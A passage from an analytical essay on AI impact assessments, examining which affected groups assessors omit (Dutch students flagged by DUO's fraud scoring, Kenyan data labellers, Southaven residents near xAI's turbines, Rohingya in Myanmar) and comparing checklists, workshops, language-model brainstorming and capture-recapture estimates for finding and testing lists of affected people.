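People may decide not to apply for many reasons. The form may be too long, or they may be ashamed to claim. Human fraud inspectors might scare them just as much. An agency could reasonably object to being blamed for a rumour, and it may want to deter people who aren't entitled. These problems make it harder to measure how much harm the system causes, but they don't justify leaving non-applicants off the list of affected people, especially when the agency could compare the number of claims before and after launch.

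### People a model puts in the same group

Dutch students who live away from home get a larger grant than those who live with their parents. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, wanted to catch students who lied about where they lived. Between 2012 and 2023 it gave more than 350,000 students a risk score, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). Students scored higher if they were young, were on a vocational course, or lived close to their parents.

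The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based these criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. DataGuidance reports that DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Some received a home visit, and some had to pay fines and return part of their grants.

In 2023, an investigation by several Dutch news organisations revealed that students with a migration background had undergone most of the checks. The government later set aside €61 million to repay around 10,000 people (Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*), an average of about €6,100 each. It has since accepted liability for the unjustified home visits (Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*) and set aside another €80 million for payments of up to €2,000 (Erasmus Magazine's *Students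 discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*).

A student in this position had no way to know what she had in common with the others. She might have known that an inspector had visited several of her friends, but not that DUO was looking for young vocational students who lived near their parents. No law protects people for living near their parents. If she had asked for her own record, she would have found her age, course and address recorded correctly.

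The literature on group privacy starts from that last problem. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2017 that profiling can harm people as members of a group, whereas data protection law mostly gives rights to identifiable individuals. Each student could have corrected an error in her own file, but none had a right that would have revealed how DUO treated the group.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find such a group without any data on ethnicity. Their software begins with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chance of a high-risk label varies most, then checks on separate data whether the worst-treated cluster differs from everyone else. In records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, that cluster contained more vocational students, more living near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. These results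 broadly matched what an earlier audit had found using national statistics on migration background.

DUO's group therefore stood in for one that discrimination law already protects. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter is more concerned with groups that don't. In Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, some of these are easy to understand, such as dog owners, gamblers and "sad teens". Others make no sense to a human being, because a model has formed them from mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Her argument for protecting both kinds goes roughly as follows:

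1. Discrimination law protects traits such as race and sex partly because people can't change them.
2. A person also can't leave a group if she doesn't know that it exists, what puts her in it, or whether the criteria will be the same next week.
3. Membership of the group then works like an unchangeable trait, although only the system's design makes it so. Wachter calls this artificial immutability.
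4. The person can lose the same things that discrimination law is meant to secure, such as a job or a loan.
5. So the law should also ask whether people have any control over the criteria used to judge them.

Wachter concedes that these groups usually have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and that the organisation doesn't regard their members as inferior. They therefore fail most of the tests that courts and scholars use to decide which groups deserve protection, and the EU's Court of Justice has long resisted adding new protected groups. Wachter also concedes that there is no obvious limit to which groups could be added. People who missed three loan payments are a group too, and most people think a bank may treat them differently.

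This objection applies more strongly to a right to sue than to a line in an assessment, since describing a group doesn't make its treatment unlawful. But assessors face a similar problem in practice. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and no one can describe the risks to each. Organisations also can't easily consult people who don't know they belong to the same group. Testing a finished system for clusters of people it treats badly, as Holstege and colleagues did, seems more promising than trying to name every cluster beforehand.

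None of the definitions excludes the students as individuals, since each student was a client, a data subject and the subject of a decision. Rules that list traits can still miss the group. Canada's Gender-based Analysis Plus includes age, education and geography, which are close to DUO's three criteria, but an analyst who considered each one separately might not notice their combined effect.

For DUO, the main cause was that no assessment was required. The scoring began in 2012, and the EU's data protection assessment became compulsory only in 2018. Even now, Article 27 of the AI Act might not cover the scoring. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this kind of profiling, but under recital 12 it should not apply to systems that only carry out rules written by people. Canada's directive would probably have covered the scoring, because its scope guide includes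 rules that people developed from their "experience, judgment, discretion and critical thought". From 2018 onwards, the assessor seems more responsible for the omission, since anyone at DUO could have asked who the young vocational students living near their parents were.

None of the three causes quite explains the omission of a group that a model builds from mouse movements. The definition may cover the group's members and the duty may apply, but even an honest assessor couldn't have named the group before the model created it.

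### Workers who label data and moderate content

In January 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that its software could learn to filter out such text. OpenAI paid their employer, a contractor called Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

Sama also employed people in Nairobi to moderate posts for Facebook. In 2023 more than 180 of them sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a doctor had assessed the 144 who volunteered and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were claimants in a lawsuit, and there was no comparison group, so the figure isn't evidence of how common the condition is among moderators generally.

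The word "use" in the AI Act's definition excludes data workers, and Canada's questions about clients and the department's own staff don't cover them either. NIST's definition has neither limit, so an organisation that follows it and leaves these workers out does so by choice.

The moral case for including these workers is obvious. They had to read and label disturbing material to make the chatbot less likely to show it to users. An assessment that records the safer chatbot as a benefit is incomplete if it omits the effect on these workers.

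The usual reply is that labour law should deal with this. That reply is strong on remedies, because a legal claim can help pay workers' medical bills and an impact assessment cannot. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by more than 10,000 people who had moderated content for its contractors in the United States. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis.

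Labour law helped the moderators in Nairobi less. Meta argued that it didn't employ them and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. After suing, the moderators spent about 18 months arguing over whether a court could hear their case, until the Kenyan Court of Appeal allowed it to proceed in September 2024. Labour law works best when the worker and the company with the money are in the same country and have a contract with each other, and outsourcing often removes both conditions.

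Some deployers are poorly placed to assess the effects on data workers. A Dutch hospital that buys a chatbot may be four contracts away from the people who labelled its training data, and would probably just repeat the supplier's assurances. The developer knows which contractor it hired and can change the terms, so supply-chain law is a better fit. A 2024 EU directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, but lawmakers have since narrowed and delayed it. Until most AI developers have such a duty, the case for leaving these workers out of assessments relies on protection that many of them don't have.

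### People living near data centres and their power plants

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its models in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It installed as many as 35 gas turbines to power its first data centre there before the county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. It put the turbines for the next one, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

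The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines at Southaven without air permits between August and December 2025. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes at least 27 turbines, which can generate at least 495 megawatts and could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The headline of *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a much higher alleged figure of over 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. It is unclear why the figures differ, and no court has yet accepted either.

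People downwind of the plant easily fit NIST's definition. They also fit the approach in American environmental law, which covers anyone who breathes the fumes. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and a state air permit is not a federal action, so it doesn't by itself require a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The neighbours were left out mainly because neither set of rules obliged xAI to assess anything.

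Article 27 would not help much even if it applied, because its phrase "use in the specific context" directs each deployer to its own small share of the electricity. If a bank's loan model accounted for a millionth of the Southaven plant's output, its share of the 1,700 tons would be 3.4 pounds a year. No bank would list Southaven's residents as likely to be affected by that amount, although the data centre's users together account for all 1,700 tons.

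Canada's rules are slightly broader. An old draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, describes the lowest impact level as little or no impact on the rights or interests of an individual, a community, an organisation, society or the environment. An assessor could mention a power plant under "community" and "environment", but the rest of the form would still focus on clients.

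A resident near the turbines might gain little from being included in a loan model's assessment, because the assessor knows nothing about turbines and the air is equally dirty whatever the model is used for. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, allows a court to order pollution controls. The NAACP is also seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which could total as much as $3.4 million a day if a court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation.

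Residents have found this protection slow and uncertain. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it wouldn't need permits for its turbines because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. As a result, the permit process, which would have let neighbours comment, never took place.

The federal government then asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed over the NAACP's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the suit alone (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), the Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare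 that the government does have this power.

On 30 October Judge Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told the company its position, but held that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the state's rules. She also confirmed that the NAACP was entitled to sue under the Act (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Nobody has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

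Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls lawsuits like this one a last resort for communities when regulators fail. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in describing them that way, but the description fits these events. The neighbours' protection has depended on a national organisation with lawyers and a judge who disagreed with the state regulator.

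Pollution law has much stronger remedies than an AI assessment, but it didn't give people in Southaven a public account of the harm before it started, which is the purpose of an assessment. The sensible remedy is to require that account from whoever builds the power plant. Asking thousands of customers to estimate their few pounds of nitrogen oxides would create a lot of paperwork without producing a useful total. But asking large AI developers one question, where their electricity comes from, would take little effort, and residents would at least learn whose models the nearby plant was powering.

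### People in other countries

Facebook's role in Myanmar is still the clearest example of how people can be harmed through a system that a company runs from another country. By 2018 about 18 million people there used the site. Reuters reported that year that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In November 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence. According to the UN, more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh since August 2017. The army drove them out, and nobody can say how many would have stayed at home if Facebook had removed more posts.

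Metcalf and colleagues found no mention of the refugee crisis in the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned. In this case the assessor left the refugees out, even though no definition prevented naming them.

The same people would face other obstacles under the AI rules. The list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act doesn't include ordinary social media feeds, so Article 27 would impose no duty. The Act also applies to affected persons "located in the Union", which excludes a Rohingya family in a camp in Bangladesh. Canada's directive protects foreigners abroad, but only as clients. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments because the systems can influence whether people must separate from their spouses or children. A husband waiting abroad for a decision about his wife's right to stay in Canada isn't the client, though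 he has as much to lose as she does.

These omissions have different causes. The Myanmar case is evidence of an assessor's failure, the gap in the EU's treatment of social media is a missing duty, and a definition excludes the Canadian husband.

Foreigners have a particularly good claim to inclusion because they have few other ways to influence the company. They can't vote where it is based, and their own regulator may have no power over it. European environmental law already gives people across a border a chance to comment on a nuclear power station.

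One argument for leaving out people abroad is that their own governments are usually better placed to protect them. If a Canadian firm sells a credit-scoring system to banks in Brazil, Brazilian regulators will understand the borrowers better than an assessor in Toronto, and might resent being told which of their citizens are vulnerable. Assessors of a worldwide service would also have to study well over a hundred countries, and would probably assess most of them badly.

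That argument assumes the government wants to protect the people concerned. Myanmar's government did not recognise most Rohingya as citizens, and its army was attacking them. A workable rule might let a company rely on local regulators in most places but require its own assessment where the state is a likely source of the harm. Before starting that assessment, the company would need staff who could read the local language.

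## How assessors draw up the list of affected people

Assessors who have a definition of affected people must still identify the people it covers. NIST's definition includes the baker's employee, for instance, but someone at the bank has to think of him. Assessors may work through a printed list of groups, discuss the system with colleagues, ask people outside the organisation, or have a language model suggest names. They overlook different people with each method, so an assessor who always uses the same one will probably keep making the same omissions.

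### Checklists and prompts

The New Zealand government's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) combines a checklist of groups with prompts for discussion. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, prepared it for public bodies, which can use all or part of it. If an algorithm could have a real effect on people's rights, opportunities or access to services, the project team holds a workshop as early as it can. The suggested participants include data scientists, lawyers, privacy advisers, experts on Māori data and the staff who will use the algorithm. The guide also suggests community advocates, but firmly recommends them only for projects in which the public helps design the system.

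The participants start from a description of the algorithm and its purpose. They answer prompts about people the algorithm affects directly (such as those whose data it processes), people it affects less obviously, and people who use it. They then consider 13 groups, including Māori, refugees and migrants, older people, people in rural areas and prisoners. The result is a table of potential benefits and harms for each group.

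One of the guide's prompts covers people with a significant interest "based on their relationship to other Impacted People". This could lead a bank to list the baker's employee, whereas nothing in Canada's questionnaire would. However, the guide's examples are parents, guardians, children and wider family, so a hurried team might list only relatives.

The main weakness of a checklist is that a team using it can overlook groups that aren't on it. A team could consider all 13 groups and never think of young vocational students who live near their parents, the group that DUO's fraud checks singled out. A completed checklist can also make the search look finished when it isn't. Still, a checklist takes very little effort to use, and it reminds even an inexperienced team of groups that governments have often neglected.

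Two other instructions in the guide may help the team account for people who aren't on the checklist. The team describes the worst case both when the algorithm fails and when it works as intended, which gives it a reason to consider the families of people the algorithm correctly refuses. If the team can't answer a question, the missing answer counts towards the algorithm's risk profile. In Canada, by contrast, an unknown answer gets the lowest risk score.

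### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, divides affected people into direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who use neither. The designers usually do this sorting. They list the users, then everyone else the system might affect, and record how each group could gain or lose.

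*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor is a direct stakeholder, while the patient, families, carers, insurers and hospital administrators are indirect stakeholders.

This division helps a software team consider people other than its customers, but the labels can mislead. In New Zealand's table, the same patient is directly affected because the algorithm processes her data. In value sensitive design, "indirect" describes a person's contact with the software, not how much that person could lose. A hospital that borrowed from both methods could list patients as "indirect" and then give them less attention, although a wrong note about an allergy could kill them.

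Like Goodin's list of voters, the list of indirect stakeholders has no natural end. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* accepts that naming them all can seem impossible, and recommends identifying the most consequential ones early and involving them throughout the design. But the assessor's regress applies here too, since designers won't learn how much is at stake for a group they have already cut. If they recorded which groups they cut and why, a reviewer could at least challenge their guesses.

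### Analysis by the project team

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.) A team that followed HUDERIA in the usual order would take these steps:

1. The team reads the project's own documents, such as the business case, and does desk research if necessary. It notes whom the system might affect and who might affect the system.
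2. It estimates how serious each harm could be, how many people would suffer it, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It uses these estimates to decide how much further assessment the system needs, if any.
4. If it decides to engage stakeholders, it analyses each group's interests, rights and vulnerabilities. It gives particular thought to people at disproportionate risk and people with little influence over the system.
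5. Its members reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, and look for missing viewpoints. HUDERIA calls this positionality reflection.
6. The team sets objectives, chooses a method and talks to people.
7. It reassesses the harms in the light of what it has learned, and looks for gaps.

The team uses its uncorrected list to decide whether it needs steps 4 to 6, which might correct that list. Suppose the bank lists only loan applicants and reasons that most of them can borrow elsewhere. The risk looks small, so the bank skips engagement and never hears about the employees. This is another example of the assessor's regress. HUDERIA lets teams change the order of the steps, so a careful bank could talk to outsiders first.

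Unlike the EU's Article 27, HUDERIA also includes a question about whether the system could do more damage alongside other systems that serve similar purposes.

A team's brainstorm tends to reflect its members, and positionality reflection addresses this by having them consider their own backgrounds. A team of salaried homeowners might realise that none of them has ever worked for a small business. They still wouldn't know what someone who had would say, but they would have a reason to invite such a person.

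Even a varied team may not use everything its members know. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, describe two familiar problems with unstructured brainstorming: people have to wait for others to finish speaking, and they hold back ideas for fear of judgement. One structured alternative they tested is empathy mapping. The team chooses two people with a stake in the system, one easy to relate to and one not, and works out what each would see, hear, think and feel. Choosing someone unfamiliar should lead the team to consider people outside its own circle, though a team that picks from the organiser's ready-made characters is again working from a checklist.

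The Council of Europe is still adding practical material to HUDERIA. On 25 February 2026, its ministers' deputies took note of resources for the opening risk analysis (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). In April, a committee discussed draft guidance on engaging stakeholders. Members liked the approach but called for more attention to people whom a system could affect indirectly (Council of Europe, *Draft Meeting Report*, 2026).

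The UK government's *Stakeholder engagement process activity booklet* presents a similar analysis as questions, such as which groups have the least power and whose rights the system might affect. The first question for identifying stakeholders is which groups are already interested in the system or its field. This is easy to answer but favours groups with a spokesperson, so a team in a hurry would do better to start with the question about power.

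The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives non-binding guidance on fitting the same work into an organisation's ordinary management. The organisation decides when to assess a system and who is responsible, carries out the assessment, has it approved, and reviews it later. The written record covers the system, its data, its setting, the "interested parties" and the foreseeable benefits and harms.

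In ISO's management standards, an interested party is anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected. That would include the Three Mile Island residents whose fear American law disregarded. It also includes investors, suppliers and regulators. A company will already have a list of these business contacts, and is likely to make the mistake of copying it and adding "the public" at the end.

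There is no agreed standard for how to do this well. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, by Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, cites a 2023 review of 38 assessment methods, which found that most cover effects on stakeholders but that the methods differ widely in detail and procedure. The paper proposes criteria for judging a method, including whether it requires assessors to identify external stakeholders and lets those people comment on the findings. These criteria would identify methods that don't require assessors to look for affected people, but an organisation could meet all five engagement criteria and still miss the people who suffer most.

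### Workshops and open consultation

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published an assessment process for teams seeking access to medical images from the National Health Service. A team first answers questions about possible harms on its own. It then presents the project at a workshop to patients and members of the public, who discuss what might go wrong and for whom. The team revises its assessment, and a committee considers it when deciding whether to release the images.

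The committee's power matters as much as the workshop because it gives a team that needs the images a strong reason to answer the participants' concerns.

The team drafts its assessment before the workshop, which gives participants something concrete to criticise, but they may stay close to the draft. If it describes only patients who receive a wrong diagnosis, the discussion could easily miss people whose scans the hospital delays because the software ranked other patients higher. An organiser could reduce this risk by having participants write down whom they think the system affects before they see the team's list.

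The workshop also depends on whom the organiser recruits. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) puts deciding whom to engage before choosing a method. This order makes sense because an organiser who starts by choosing an online survey will hear mainly from people who fill in online surveys. But the organiser still needs a list of affected people to start from.

An open consultation does not require a list of affected people, but it tends to reach organisations with staff who watch for official notices, such as trade associations and campaign groups.

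Organisers can also ask each participant who else the system might affect, then contact those people and ask them the same question. This method, called snowballing, could lead organisers from the baker to her employee in one step. It relies on who participants know, so it works badly for finding isolated people.

### Lists generated by language models

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a program that automates snowballing. The program starts with a description of a system and a few roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. A language model takes on each role in turn and names others who are "significantly impacted by or have influence over this system". The program merges roles with very similar descriptions and repeats the process until no new ones appear or it reaches a set number of rounds. If each role suggested four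 new ones, five roles would become 25 after one round and 125 after two.

The model then plays all these roles, passes ideas between them and produces a ranked list of risks. In the version that scored highest for novelty, a risk ranks higher if it comes from roles that connect otherwise separate parts of the network.

Two features of the program could distort the list of people. Its question covers both people a system affects and people who influence it, so the answers include product managers and IT managers, whom assessors were unlikely to forget. The program also merges similar roles, which could remove a small group, for example by merging "applicants who use a screen reader" into "applicants".

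Zhou and colleagues tested the program on companion chatbots. They compared its output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops, and found a match for 108 of the risks, or 44%. Because that figure counts risks and pools the output of all the systems they compared, it doesn't show what share of the affected groups the program found.

The program also scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a single model asked to act as an expert. But the comparison included only risks that matched one of the practitioners' own, so it left out any risk that no practitioner had thought of. Finding such risks is the main reason to use the tool. One of the top-scoring risks, raised by a simulated parent, was that a child would rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already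 documented this harm. This is the kind of error to expect from a language model, which tends to repeat what people often write about.

In a second trial, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from practitioners' risks and six from the program's. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel, which involves repeatedly asking what would happen next. Teams that started from the program's risks listed 21.1 risks on average, and the others listed 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later ones.

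This is encouraging because linked third parties usually appear among the later consequences. For example, an applicant loses a job offer, and then her children have to move school. But 11 teams is a small sample, the trial counted risks rather than the groups of people in them, and a longer list isn't necessarily better.

Govers and colleagues found more mixed results in ten workshops with 54 participants. AI assistance improved the quality of assessments for a companion chatbot, but did little for those of software that allocates donated kidneys. They suggest that current AI may be of limited help with tasks that need deep expertise. That would seriously limit its use in finding affected people, since it may take a transplant specialist to see which patients would lose their place in the queue. Participants also used the AI less while generating ideas than while organising them. The researchers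 recommend that AI offer hints during idea generation, and only when a team is stuck.

That study measured qualities such as plausibility and uniqueness, along with how participants felt about the session. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) comes closer to measuring completeness, but only against its own results. In its three test cases, including a diagnosis assistant for surgeons, software based on language models infers the risks for each stakeholder. All the inferred risks together count as "the complete set of possible risks", so this standard can't reveal a risk that the software missed for every stakeholder.

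The evidence for earlier tools has the same gap. AHA! (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) combines types of AI failure with types of stakeholder to make short scenarios. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the resulting harms, and together they gave more varied answers than either did alone. Nine professionals tried the tool, and some found stakeholders they believed they would otherwise have missed. Farsight (Zijie Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows developers a tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms while they write instructions for a model. In a study of 42 developers, participants were better at spotting harms on their own after using Farsight, and rated it more useful than existing resources.

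None of these studies measured how many of the people a system actually affected were on the list. They give some reason to think that a model can add to a human team's ideas. Zhou and colleagues recommend using their program only to prepare for discussions with people, and warn against giving its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from stakeholders.

### Two lists for a résumé screening tool

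The table below shows how much the method can matter. In the example, a company replaces its human resources (HR) manager with a tool that chooses which applicants to interview. One column applies New Zealand's prompts and checklist to this case, although they are meant for public bodies. The other gives the list that GPT-4, now an old model, produced for Tantalaki.

| People | New Zealand's prompts and checklist | GPT-4's list |
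|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Included | Included |
| Applicants from disadvantaged groups | Many specific groups, such as older people, refugees and people in rural areas | One entry, with women, ethnic minorities and disabled people as examples |
| Applicants' families | Included | Included |
| The company's other staff | Only those who use or oversee the tool | Included |
| Trade unions | Arguably covered by a prompt about people with ethical concerns | Included |
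| Other companies in the industry | Not included | Included |
| Past employees whose records trained the tool | Arguably covered by a prompt about data | Not included |
| The former HR manager | Not included | Not included |
| People who expect a rejection and don't apply | Not included | Not included |

The checklist is better at separating applicants into groups whom the tool might treat differently, while GPT-4's list covers more organisations and more of the company's own staff. An assessor who used both would get a longer list than either method gives alone, but would still miss the last two rows.

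GPT-4's instructions also included a sample list for a bank's loan system, which the table does not show. The sample named applicants, their families and friends, employees, other banks, society, women and ethnic minorities. GPT-4 listed seven groups that the hiring tool would affect but that would have no control over it. Six of them have a counterpart in the sample, and the seventh was trade unions and advocacy groups. A different sample might well have produced a different list, so an assessor who uses a model should run it several times with different examples, or with none.

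The former HR manager is the most surprising omission. The question to GPT-4 stated that the tool had replaced this person, but the answer mentioned only the "remaining HR staff". New Zealand's list of groups doesn't include the manager either. However, in another part of the guide, the team describes how people do the work now and what the algorithm will change. An honest description would have to mention the person who used to read the résumés.

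## How methods for finding affected people could be tested

Nobody has a complete list of the people an AI system affects, so researchers have nothing to check an assessor's list against. Both lists for the résumé screening tool left out the former HR manager, and we know this only because the description of the tool mentioned that person. If both lists also left out a group that nobody has thought of, comparing them would not reveal it.

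With a complete list of the affected groups, testers could judge an assessment mostly by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the groups actually affected that the assessors named in advance, and precision is the share of the groups they named that were actually affected. Suppose a loan system affects ten groups, and the bank names eight, of which six are among the ten. The bank's recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

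Because the complete list of affected people is unknown, researchers need substitutes for it. They can compare several lists with each other, estimate what all the lists missed, wait to see who is harmed, redraw the boundary of the assessment, or run an experiment. Other fields have tried all of these methods, though rarely to find affected people.

### Agreement between independent teams

The easiest test to run is to give several teams the same description of a system, have each list the affected groups separately, and compare the lists. A common measure of overlap is the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one team names 20 groups, another names 15, and 10 are on both lists, the teams have named 25 different groups and their overlap is 10/25, or 40%. This measure also depends on the lengths of the lists. Even if the first team had named all 15 of the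 second team's groups, the overlap would have been only 15/20, or 75%.

Researchers would first have to decide when two entries refer to the same group. "Small borrowers' staff" and "employees of sole traders" probably do, but "families" and "children" may not. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, which reports an experiment discussed below, dealt with a similar problem by counting distinct categories of harm, because participants could list very similar harms several times.

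Low agreement would be a bad result, because whether the baker's employee counts would depend on which official fills in the form. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the form's questions may have prompted the same answers. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students worked in teams to complete one of three assessment templates for an imagined video chatbot. Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's template, which explicitly asked about stereotyping, listed it as a top concern, and no one who had used the other two templates did.

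Teams that use the same template may therefore agree because it gave them the same ideas, and they may leave out the same people for the same reason. Agreement between teams using different methods would be better evidence, but it would still show only that the results are consistent, and consistent results can be wrong.

### Estimating how many groups every team missed

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For example, they might catch 20 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 15, of which 10 have marks. Since two-thirds of the second catch is marked, the 20 marked fish are probably about two-thirds of the total, so the lake holds about 30.

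Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several inspectors have read it, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The same calculation works for lists of affected groups:

1. One team names 20 groups and another names 15, with 10 on both lists. Together they have named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25.
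2. The second team named 10 of the first team's 20 groups, which is half.
3. If the second team is equally good at finding the groups that the first team missed, its 15 groups are half of all the groups there are.
4. The estimated total is therefore 30, or 20 × 15 / 10.
5. Since the teams have named 25, they have both missed about five.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared groups. If the teams had shared eight groups instead of ten, the estimate would have been 37.5, with about ten missing. In the original example, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 36 groups, so the teams could have missed between 0 and 11. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such intervals to a single figure because intervals give more information.

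A more serious problem is that the third step assumes the teams don't tend to overlook the same groups. Suppose the loan system also affects 12 groups that neither team would think of, perhaps because everyone on both teams has a salaried job at a large organisation. The true total is now 42, but the lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30. The teams would report about five missing groups when there are 17.

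Very obvious groups also make the estimate too low. If the ten shared groups are ones that any team would name, such as applicants and loan officers, finding them is little evidence of how well the teams search. Without those ten, the teams' lists contain ten and five groups, with none in common. The formula then gives 10 × 5 / 0, which has no finite answer, so there could be a very large number of less obvious groups.

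Software inspection has the same weakness. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The two-team example therefore helps explain the arithmetic, but a real study would need at least four teams.

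Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommend a model that allows for some faults being easier to find than others. Such a model should help with very obvious groups, but it can't reveal a group that no team has any chance of naming. Few of the developers Kallina and colleagues surveyed expected their system to affect people who didn't use it, so such groups may be common.

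The best precaution is to choose teams with different experience, such as bank staff, debt advisers and trade unionists. Running the same language model four times would not be the same as using four inspectors, because each run depends on the same training.

Irrelevant entries, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If the second team added ten groups that the system doesn't affect and that the first team hadn't named, the formula would give 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Someone therefore has to check whether the entries are plausible before applying the formula.

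### Checking old lists against later harm

Researchers can also wait until a system has been in use for some years, then compare the assessment with complaints, court cases and compensation records. This measures recall, though only among the groups in those records.

A good precedent for the measure is *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, which checked the environmental impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, against ten years of later monitoring and research. The statement had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there, though it did less well on mammals. The check also showed that the pilot field survey had been of little value, whereas the literature review was an integral part of the statement.

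The closest precedent with people comes from a University College London project that combined library, building access and identity cards into one system with 30,000 users. *StakeNet* tested a form of snowballing on this project. The method found stakeholders and their roles with high recall, including a critical role that the project team had overlooked.

The researcher, Soo Ling Lim, could measure recall because the project had already finished. According to Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), Lim used project documents and interviews to build a reference list of 85 people. One round of the study started with 22 names and ended with 127, so at least 42 of them, or a third, would count as mistakes when checked against that list. But some of those 42 may have been real stakeholders whom the documents had missed. Shape of Code also warns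 of hindsight bias, since the people making the recommendations already knew how the project had turned out.

Most of these stakeholders were probably easier to trace than the people a loan system harms, because a university knows who runs its library. For AI systems, researchers would have to build the reference list from scattered reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) shows that such reports can be collected and coded on a large scale. It gathered 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed children or put them at risk, 1,143 of them from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Each incident was coded by hand for one harm to the individual child and one to a wider population or institution. A study of recall could use the same approach but record every group harmed.

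The categories would have to be narrower than those in some existing work. *AI Harmonics* (2025) sorts incidents by who suffered, but its categories include "vulnerable groups" and "general public", which are so broad that almost any assessment would get credit for naming them.

Public records also miss a lot of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats counts from incident databases as a lower bound for most forms of harm, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as a key limitation. These gaps can inflate measured recall because the people most likely to appear in the records, such as applicants with a case number and a lawyer, are also the easiest for an assessor to think of. Suppose the bank named six of the eight groups in the records, for a recall of 75%. If the system also harmed four groups that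 never reached the records, and the bank missed them all, its true recall was 50%.

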